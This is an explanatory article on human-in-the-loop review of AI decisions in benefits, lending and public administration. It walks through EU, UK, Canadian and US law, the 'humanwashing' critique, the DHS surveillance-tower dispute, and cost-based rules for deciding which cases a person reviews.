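# Human-in-the-loop decision processes and trustworthy AI in companies and government

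## What a human-in-the-loop process is and why it is expected to earn trust

In a human-in-the-loop process, a person must approve, change or reject the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Companies and public bodies use these processes in lending, recruitment, medicine and welfare, where a wrong decision can deny someone a loan, a job or a timely diagnosis. The reviewer is the person who judges the individual outputs, such as a caseworker, loan officer or doctor. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its own decisions.

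Much of the official language on the subject goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group wrote in 2019. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements, including human agency and oversight. A deployer can provide this oversight through a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) similarly tells departments to ensure that people validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced.

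Companies and agencies that use human review generally want to make fewer wrong decisions and to have public confidence in the decisions they make. Much of the dispute about human review concerns the possibility that it can raise public confidence without reducing errors.

### One benefit claim, from data to committee

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of an automated welfare system processing a claim in which income records conflict with what the claimant declared. A hypothetical claim with the same conflict shows how the stages fit together.

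A man applies for housing support and declares that he earns €900 a month. The agency collects his payroll record, which shows €1,400 for the latest month. The AI system compares the record with the €1,200 limit for support and recommends refusal.

The recommendation goes to a caseworker, the reviewer, and the claim waits until she decides. Her screen shows the recommended refusal, a confidence score and a one-line reason, which is that the man's recorded earnings are above the limit. That line is an explanation, meaning information about why a system produced an output, or how it behaves in general, for someone who must act on it. The caseworker asks the man for his payslips and finds that €500 of the latest payment was back pay for earlier months, which the scheme does not count. She awards the support. Her decision to depart from the AI recommendation is an override.

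The agency then stores the data, the recommendation, the decision, the reason for it and the caseworker's name. Every quarter, a committee reads a summary of these records. Committees of this kind, such as a public agency's AI board or a bank's model risk committee, approve, limit or stop the use of AI systems. In this example, the members notice that caseworkers keep overriding recommendations to refuse claims that involve back pay, so they bar the system from recommending refusal in such claims until the supplier has corrected it.

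The same claim can pass through the same stages with a worse result. If the caseworker accepts the payroll figure because the system produced it, and never asks for payslips, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it or despite having such evidence. If she approves the refusal without opening the file because forty others are waiting, she is rubber-stamping. In both cases the record contains her name and an approval, as it would after a careful review of a correct refusal. The agency needs her to show appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The EDPS regards a decision as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

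With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The agency's system would send the man his refusal, and a supervisor would follow the day's outcomes on a screen. If the supervisor did nothing, the refusal would stand, whereas with a human in the loop the claim would wait until someone acted on it. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication for people who run clinical trials, uses nearly the same definitions and warns that "human in the loop" is often used loosely in practice.

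In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the type of human oversight to the level of risk. They recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks, such as an AI system that screens patients for a clinical trial, and a human on the loop for low risks, such as processing non-serious side-effect reports, where the system passes the cases it cannot handle to a person. A human in command holds ultimate authority over the system and its objectives, a role that belongs largely to the committee in the benefits agency. These roles can overlap. The paper's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects individual AI predictions, which a human in the loop also does.

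The distinction is more pressing with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves using tools such as databases, email or code. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, explains in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that once a system acts on its own recommendations, the person overseeing it moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

### The argument in premises

Supporters seldom set out their case as one argument, but official guidance and practitioners' accounts supply each of its steps:

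1. Design gives the reviewer what the task needs.
2. The reviewer catches errors and handles unusual cases.
3. A named person answers for the decision.
4. Explanation lets a committee judge the system.
5. Therefore the decisions deserve trust.

The design premise comes first because the others depend on it. Human-centred design means basing a system's design on a study of its users, their tasks and their working conditions, and testing the system with those users. Such a study should show, for instance, that caseworkers cannot judge an income conflict without payslips. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. The first two depend largely on design. The UK Government asks departments to document where meaningful review takes place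 and what additional information the reviewer will consider. For this premise to hold, the deployer has to choose suitable cases for review, design a workable task and screen, and give the reviewer useful explanations and enough time to use them.

The strongest argument for human review is that a person can look for facts that never entered the data. Even a better model could not have identified the back pay if the payroll feed did not list it separately. The EDPS also mentions undocumented hardship. It regards review before an output takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind, because the harm has not yet happened. Kandikatla and Radeljić give a medical example in which a physician avoids false positives by checking an AI reading of a retinal scan against the patient's reports and a physical examination.

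Whether review raises accuracy overall is a matter of arithmetic. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, imagines a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. In 100 cases the system makes 10 errors. If the reviewing doctors correct half of these, they gain 5 cases, and they must spoil fewer than 5 of the 90 correct diagnoses to come out ahead. More generally, let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right, and *s* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Accuracy after review is then

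*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which exceeds *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* × *s*. For a system that is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*. For one that is right 98% of the time, it has to be more than 49 times *s*. A more accurate system therefore leaves the reviewer with a harder job.

The formula counts all errors alike. A benefits agency may reasonably think a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful award, and a reviewer who mainly prevents wrongful refusals could be worth having even if she reduces overall accuracy to some extent. The premise still needs evidence about which errors reviewers correct and which they introduce, especially since experiments have found automation bias.

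The accountability premise could hold even if review caught no errors. Ali Shah, who leads responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture, argues in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people who apply for a loan rely on there being somebody who helped make the decision and can be held to account for it. He sees this as part of relying on a business or service. The UK Government asks each project to nominate a senior responsible owner, a named official accountable for the project's use of AI. It also tells end-users to assume responsibility for the outputs of the systems they use, and holds that responsibility always rests with the public organisation.

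Three parties are therefore answerable for one refused claim, and the caseworker is the easiest to find. Laux refers to Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a failure of the technology, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Naming a person as responsible for a decision supports the expectation of trust only if that person had the power to decide otherwise. Legal duties must specify who has to hold that power, and working conditions must not undermine it.

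The committee premise extends the argument from single cases to the whole system. The UK Government says departments should have an AI review board or a programme-level board, with documented routes for review and escalation, and should document every stage of a system's life in a form that the relevant people can easily understand. The committee in the benefits agency sees counts, reasons and summaries rather than the man's payslips, and its judgement can be no better than the information it receives. Committees therefore need their own explanations, separate from the line of reasons on the caseworker's screen.

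The decisions deserve trust only if someone has examined the results and found them good. The first four premises don't guarantee this, because a committee that is able to examine the records and judge the system may not do so, or may judge the system to be poor. Checks on whether review works have to fill this gap. Without them, the premises describe only how the process is meant to work.

### Trust and trustworthiness

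Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system merits that reliance. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. The UK Government uses the phrase "justified trust" for when the public trusts a trustworthy AI system because it recognises that the system's developers built it competently, responsibly and ethically.

An In-Mind article reports strong evidence that adding a person to an AI process can make both people subject to AI decisions and the wider public more willing to adopt it. Laux summarises the empirical studies in the same way, and notes that trust is a good predictor of use, which is why businesses and governments care about it. The In-Mind article suggests that people expect a person to prevent bad outcomes, consider individual circumstances and show empathy. They also think they could talk to a person and perhaps change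 the decision, ask for reasons, or hold someone accountable. Even a purely symbolic role may help by making the process familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

The article gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength. Some of the findings also come from people who were imagining future uses of AI rather than facing a decision of their own. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, covers other factors that matter to the public. It includes Aoki's 2020 experiment in Japan, which found higher trust in government chatbots for simple, structured services, and Martinho's 2024 Portuguese survey, which identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important elements in building trust. Attitudes may also change over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative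 AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, found lower acceptance of AI in the later wave, so growing familiarity with the technology does not guarantee greater acceptance.

To judge whether its process is trustworthy, a deployer can check most of these public beliefs against it. If the caseworker has no authority to change a refusal, the claimant gains nothing by persuading her. If her screen shows only a score, she cannot explain the decision to him. In-Mind describes the result as unwarranted trust, in which the person's presence makes the system look more trustworthy and helps it spread without changing the decisions. This could harm claimants, who have less reason to appeal if they believe a person has weighed their file.

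### The humanwashing charge

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, define the term, by analogy with greenwashing, as using language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing uncomfortable facts about its possible downsides. Their main example is "human in the loop". They rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and partly on Ben Green's criticism that oversight policies can legitimise flawed government algorithms.

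Wilson and colleagues point out that the word "loop" has at least two meanings. In the control of machines, a loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the moving parts, and a human supervisor can take a place. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually with no expectation that she will act. A deployer can use the phrase in the everyday sense while the public understands it in the engineering sense. Wilson and colleagues add that most decision systems have no loop, because outcomes do not routinely flow back to the sources of the information. The exception is systems that keep learning from human corrections, but they note that those corrections are meant to train the system, not to oversee it.

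The point about language is sound, but it applies to some processes more than others. The benefits agency has a slow return path, since overrides reach the committee through the records and the committee changes the system. If nobody reads the records, that path disappears and the criticism applies in full. Wilson and colleagues also leave open how common humanwashing is. They assert that the phrase "human in the loop" does not fit the decision systems now in widespread use, but they leave the studies that could show this, surveys and workplace observation of reviewers, to future work.

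They advise asking what effect the person is supposed to have on the decision and what is being done to demonstrate that effect. The EDPS sets a similar standard, defining effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A deployer that can answer both questions can respond to the charge. Some deployers have a reason not to look for the answers, because certain legal protections cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, and giving a person even a small part in the process may be enough to remove a decision from those protections.

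## What the law requires of the human reviewer

The protections that people can lose when a human reviewer is involved come mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone housing support or a loan would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

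A human can therefore be involved before a decision or after it. If a caseworker takes a real part before the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody takes part and one of the exceptions applies, the claimant can usually ask for a person to intervene afterwards. The man claiming housing support would have no right under Article 22 to contest a refusal, because the caseworker takes part in his claim, but he would normally have an ordinary right of appeal against the agency.

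### How much involvement takes a decision out of Article 22

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that address the word "solely" in Article 22. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

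The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

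The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the agency would owe borrowers no explanation and the lender would usually be unable to give one. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

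After SCHUFA, Article 22 can apply even when the process ends with a loan officer. But the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and its reasoning about the gap in legal protection depended on there being two separate companies. It is less clear how the judgment applies when an agency runs the model itself and employs the caseworker who reads its output.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025 concerns what the affected person is entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula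 is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

The Court connected this explanation to the right to contest a decision. If an automated system had refused the housing claim, the agency could tell the man that he would have qualified with recorded earnings of €1,200 or less. He could then answer that the recorded figure included back pay. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions covered by Article 22, so the claimant can also lose this guarantee if a reviewer's involvement takes the decision outside that article.

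The EU has not amended Article 22, although the European Commission proposed doing so in November 2025. The proposal would allow a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, raised the same concern.

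Member states then appear to have backed away from the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left out the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists that position's main GDPR amendments, on matters such as pseudonymised data and scientific research, and Article 22 is not among them. The text could still change, because negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

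### What the AI Act expects a reviewer to be able to do

The EU's AI Act starts from the purpose of the system. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, checking creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

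- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

To understand the system's limits, the caseworker would need to know that the payroll feed does not separate back pay from regular earnings. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product and leave others for the deployer to carry out.

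Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system makes or assists decisions that affect people, the deployer must tell them it is using the system. Article 86 gives many of these people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

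Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a human in the loop for every output. A deployer could often comply with a human on the loop, if that person can understand what is happening and step in. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Whether a reviewer has "authority" in practice depends largely on the office's working conditions.

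These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers that start work on Article 14 now must do so largely without an official technical specification.

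According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the underlying high-risk obligations have not changed. The Omnibus softened a separate duty that applies to AI more widely. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need trained reviewers under Article 26.

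### The UK, Canada and the United States

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

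The larger change lets UK organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The Act does not specify in detail what a reviewer has to do. In guidance on AI and data protection that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, expects reviewers to take an active part, weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. In June 2025 the regulator undertook to update its advice on automated decisions.

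Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so it still applies if a department adds a human reviewer. The department fills in an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects could be. The system can decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. The department must also give people an explanation and tell them how to challenge the outcome.

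In the United States, the main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, adequate training, and ways for affected people to appeal and for the public to give feedback (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards.

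| Rule | Trigger | Human role | Remedy for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing | Intervene on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Explanation; right to give a view and contest |
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses (from December 2027) | Intended purpose of the system | Understand, interpret, override and stop | Notice; explanation in many cases |
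| UK Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Information; right to make representations and contest |
| Canada's directive | System assists or replaces a federal decision-maker | Make the final decision at the two upper levels | Explanation; information on how to challenge |
| US M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversee the system, with adequate training | Opportunity to appeal, unless waived |

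In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that the US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building frameworks for government AI from measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review. He welcomes these frameworks, but objects that policymakers tend to ask whether a person can technically intervene, and much less often whether that person is in a position to scrutinise the output.

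### When a nominal reviewer is worth having

Suppose a deployer pays reviewers €40 an hour. A thorough review that takes 15 minutes costs €10, while rubber-stamping a decision in 30 seconds costs about 33 cents. The deployer could instead automate the decision openly and handle objections. If one person in 20 asks for human intervention and each request takes an hour, this costs an average of €2 per decision.

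Where the law permits open automation, using a nominal reviewer instead saves the deployer about €1.67 per decision. Where the law forbids it, the only lawful option is thorough review, and a nominal reviewer saves about €9.67 by comparison. The nominal reviewer stops being the cheapest option only if the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting cost, exceeds the saving. These figures are invented and leave out what wrong decisions cost the deployer, but the three options are likely to rank the same way by cost in many offices, since careful review takes the most staff time.

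A strict ban on automated decisions can therefore create the strongest reason to fake human involvement. The UK's looser rule weakens that reason, and the Commission's proposal for Article 22 would probably have had a similar effect on contracts. But looser rules also mean that more people receive decisions that nobody has looked at beforehand. The man with back pay would be worse off, because he would have to notice the error himself and object, probably while going without the support. The EU's rule protects him better as long as regulators can tell a nominal review from a real one. To do that, they would need evidence of what reviewers actually do, in addition to the formal record.

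The other way to remove the incentive is to make the classification independent of the reviewer. Canada does this by covering systems that merely assist. The AI Act mostly does so too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), open for consultation until 23 July, state that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement.

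There is a way out of the category, but it depends on the task. Article 6 exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
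- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system whose use is listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. The guidelines describe profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability.

The Commission interprets the conditions narrowly in its guidelines. A system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance could count as preparatory, because it does not evaluate the case. A system that produces a specific recommendation could not, because the Commission regards that output as decisive. The system that recommended refusing the housing claim would therefore fail this test, however carefully the caseworker checked the recommendation. Where the exemption depends on "proper" human review, the Commission expects the review to be meaningful and comprehensive,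 and to cover both the system's result and the elements considered in the original assessment. A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting one system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess their combined influence on the decision.

Providers still assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, so they have an incentive to describe the task favorably, rather than the reviewer's role. A tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, while one that labels the same documents "useful" or "less useful" probably would not be. The provider of a borderline product therefore has reason to call it a filing aid. Regulators can check that description against the product's outputs, which is easier than finding out how carefully thousands of employees have read those outputs.

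### The dispute over the Department of Homeland Security

The American test leaves more room for argument about the reviewer's role, because the importance of an AI output depends on what people do with it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs US border and immigration enforcement. Its published inventory of AI uses includes several tools that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but the department has classified as not high-impact. According to Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, the department's reason is that staff do not fully rely on the outputs when they make decisions or take action.

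One of these tools is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril. The tower scans the border, detects people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because the AI only signals when it detects something it was trained to recognise.

There is a reasonable case for this position. An alert that someone is standing in a stretch of desert does not identify the person or show whether they have broken the law. Agents still have to establish those facts before making an arrest. If every detection that led to an encounter were high-impact, the category could include fairly simple sensors, and agencies would spend time assessing tools that make no judgement about a person's rights.

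Froude replies that the tower determines what agents see and miss. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so where armed officers go depends on the alerts. Even an encounter without an arrest can have a significant effect on a migrant. She concludes that classifying an object as a person is the principal basis for sending agents out. She also criticises the treatment of ELITE, an app that immigration officers use to map potential deportation targets.

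Her narrower argument about the tower is more convincing than her wider one, that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. The wider argument would make almost any tool that officials consult high-impact, and the word "principal" would add nothing to the definition. The tower's output could still qualify even if agents also rely on other information, because the memo refers to "a" principal basis. Denying full reliance therefore does not show that the test is unmet. The department's point about detection describes what the tower does, but the test concerns the decisions that follow. Dispatch records could show how often agents set out because of an alert alone, and how often they looked at the image and stayed where they were.

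## Choosing which cases and actions a person reviews

Unless the law requires a person to decide, the deployer chooses which outputs a reviewer sees. It can send reviewers every case, or pick cases by what is at stake, by how confident the model is, or at random.

Suppose a British benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and has six reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for review. If they review every claim, they have 4.3 minutes for each, which is long enough to read the recommendation and glance at the file. A reviewer who needs to request payslips and work out what a payment covers will soon fall behind.

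When an organization chooses cases for review by what is at stake, people spend less time on the cases that matter least. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, divides decisions into three classes. AI can handle clear-cut decisions such as routing parcels, a person reviews exceptions such as an unusual return, and a person makes the final decision where there is a legal, regulatory or ethical question. The benefits agency might send every recommended refusal to a caseworker and let the system make awards by itself. The man with back pay would then reach a caseworker however confident the model was. But many refusals are straightforward, so caseworkers would spend much of their time confirming them.

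Review by confidence concentrates on the doubtful cases, so the agency learns little about how many of the confident recommendations are wrong. It can estimate this by also reviewing a random sample of them. Suppose the agency checks 200 of the claims that the system decided alone and expects 2% of them to be wrong. Reviewers should find about four mistakes. If they find twelve, the agency has good reason to distrust the confidence figures. The sample is too small to correct many errors itself, so it supplements the other methods.

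### The confidence rule

A cut-off such as 90% confidence is arbitrary unless the deployer ties it to costs. Let *p* be the model's confidence that its recommendation is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *c* the cost of one review, and *r* the error rate left after review. Accepting the recommendation carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Review costs *c*, plus an expected loss of *rL* from the errors that remain. The deployer should therefore send a case to a person when

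(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *rL*.

This is equivalent to *p* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, traces rules of this type to Chow's work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £2,000, a review costs £30 and reviewers leave 4% of cases wrong. The expected cost of a review is then £30 plus £80, or £110. Accepting the recommendation costs more than that on average when the chance of error is above 5.5%, so a person reviews every case below 94.5% confidence. At 90% confidence, accepting the recommendation would cost £200 on average, so review saves £90. At 97%, it would cost £60, so review would waste £50.

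The agency has to decide what to include in *L*. If it counts only its own administrative costs, and puts them at £600, the cut-off falls to 91%. Claimants between 91% and 94.5% then lose their review because the agency has left out the harm to them. However large *L* is, the cut-off can't rise above 96%, because beyond that point the reviewer makes more mistakes than the model. The agency may still want a named person to answer for decisions above 96%, but it can't justify reviewing them on grounds of accuracy.

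Wrongful refusals and wrongful awards also rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs £2,000, a wrongful award costs £500, and reviewers make mistakes in 4% of cases whichever answer is correct. The agency should then review recommended refusals when confidence is below about 97%, and recommended awards only when it is below about 80%. The thresholds are this far apart partly because wrongly overturning an award costs more than wrongly overturning a refusal.

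In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a rule for choosing which predictions an expert reviews, using predictions of whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as heavily as a review. If the expert is always right, the rule sends a prediction of safe water for review when its chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of warm water only when that chance is above 33%.

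They then compared several ways of choosing days for review, assigning a cost of 1 to each review. Using only the model's confidence produced the lowest cost, 0.416 a day. An estimator that combined six signals was slightly better at ranking the model's errors but cost 0.567. One hand-made rule sent the expert 93% of the model's errors, but to do so it sent her three-quarters of all days. It cost 1.244, about twice as much as a cost-adjusted model with no reviewer. These results come from one river and use illustrative costs. In a wider comparison of 12 models, Yu and colleagues could not establish a difference in average cost between the six-signal estimator and well-calibrated confidence. A deployer therefore has no strong reason to buy an elaborate routing system before checking its model's basic confidence scores.

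### When there are more cases than hours

Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims fall below 94.5%. The six reviewers have 720 hours between them, which gives them 21.6 minutes a case. If the number of claims doubles and the mix stays the same, 4,000 go to review and each gets 10.8 minutes. Losing three of the six reviewers instead would also halve the time per case.

The agency could keep to 21.6 minutes and let a queue grow by 2,000 claims a month. After three months, a new claimant would wait about three months for a decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on sending cases to busy experts, makes the related point that the cost of a referral varies when capacity is limited. When the queue is long, each further case delays everyone behind it, and *c* should include that delay.

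If the reviewers work twice as fast instead, each review costs £15, but they will probably miss more. If *r* rises from 4% to 8%, the expected cost of review is £175 and the cut-off falls to 91.25%. For claims between 91.25% and 94.5%, a hurried review is worse than no review.

Without more staff, the agency's remaining option is to review fewer claims and spend enough time on each. It would rank the 4,000 claims by the expected saving from review and send the top 2,000 to reviewers. At 70% confidence a review saves £490, and at 94% it saves £10. Yu and colleagues prove that this ranking makes the best use of a fixed number of reviews, provided that the estimates of risk and reviewer accuracy are right. Each extra review saves no more than the one before, so the agency keeps at least half of the saving from reviewing all 4,000 at the slower pace. But 2,000 people whose claims would have qualified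 for review a month earlier would now get a decision from the machine, so a committee should approve the change openly.

A deployer can set a limit on reviewers' workload in advance so that overload doesn't go unnoticed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, suggests a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. The deployer would track measures such as how long cases have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they override the system. If the load passes the limit, the deployer has to slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. The framework concerns AI agents, but the idea works equally well for benefit claims. If each case needs at least 20 minutes, the benefits agency would have to act once more than 2,160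 claims a month went to review.

### Where the confidence rule fails

The rule treats *p* as the real chance that the model is right, which holds only if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model is right, for example, in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. According to *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), neural networks are often overconfident. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, in which the developer divides the model's raw scores by a number chosen using past cases with known outcomes. For an overconfident model, this moves extreme confidence figures towards the middle.

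Poor calibration can be expensive. Suppose the agency's model gives 1,000 claims 96% confidence but is right on only 90% of them. Under the rule, the expected loss is £80 a claim, so the machine decides them without human review. The loss actually averages £200 a claim, so the agency misses a saving of £90 on each, or £90,000 in total.

With language models, it also matters whether a confidence score covers a single claim or a whole answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a calibrated score of 85% on a single factual claim means roughly a 15% chance of error, whereas a score for a whole answer averages over sentences of varying reliability. A case summary can therefore have a high overall score and still contain a wrong income figure.

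Averages can also hide poor results on rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. The set should contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A case goes to a person if the set contains both possible answers or neither. A system can meet the 90% target even if its sets contain the correct answer for 96% of the common cases and fewer than 1% of the rare ones, which may be the frauds or serious illnesses it is supposed to find.

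Singh and colleagues ran the method on 15 datasets, including credit default and a fraud dataset in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome raised coverage of the rarer outcome by an average of 61.7 percentage points. A deployer can likewise check calibration separately for each outcome and for groups of cases it has reason to worry about.

Even that check depends on someone having identified the group. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an atypical case. The system may have no way to do this, even when it detects high uncertainty. One of the EDPS's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which advised patients of a UK health service on what care they needed. In 2018 the healthcare regulator raised concerns about the checker's safety, including failures to detect serious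 conditions such as heart attacks.

A deployer can add a separate detector for unfamiliar data. Yu and colleagues measured how far each day's readings were from the data used to train their model, and set the estimated risk to at least 50% if the distance was too great. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the detector flagged every day's readings, so a person would have had to review them all. This gave the lowest cost at eight stations, but only assuming that reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time.

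This kind of detector would not have helped the man with back pay, because his payroll record looked like one from an ordinary refusal and the model could have been highly confident. A fixed rule would have worked better, such as sending a caseworker every claim where the declared and recorded incomes conflict.

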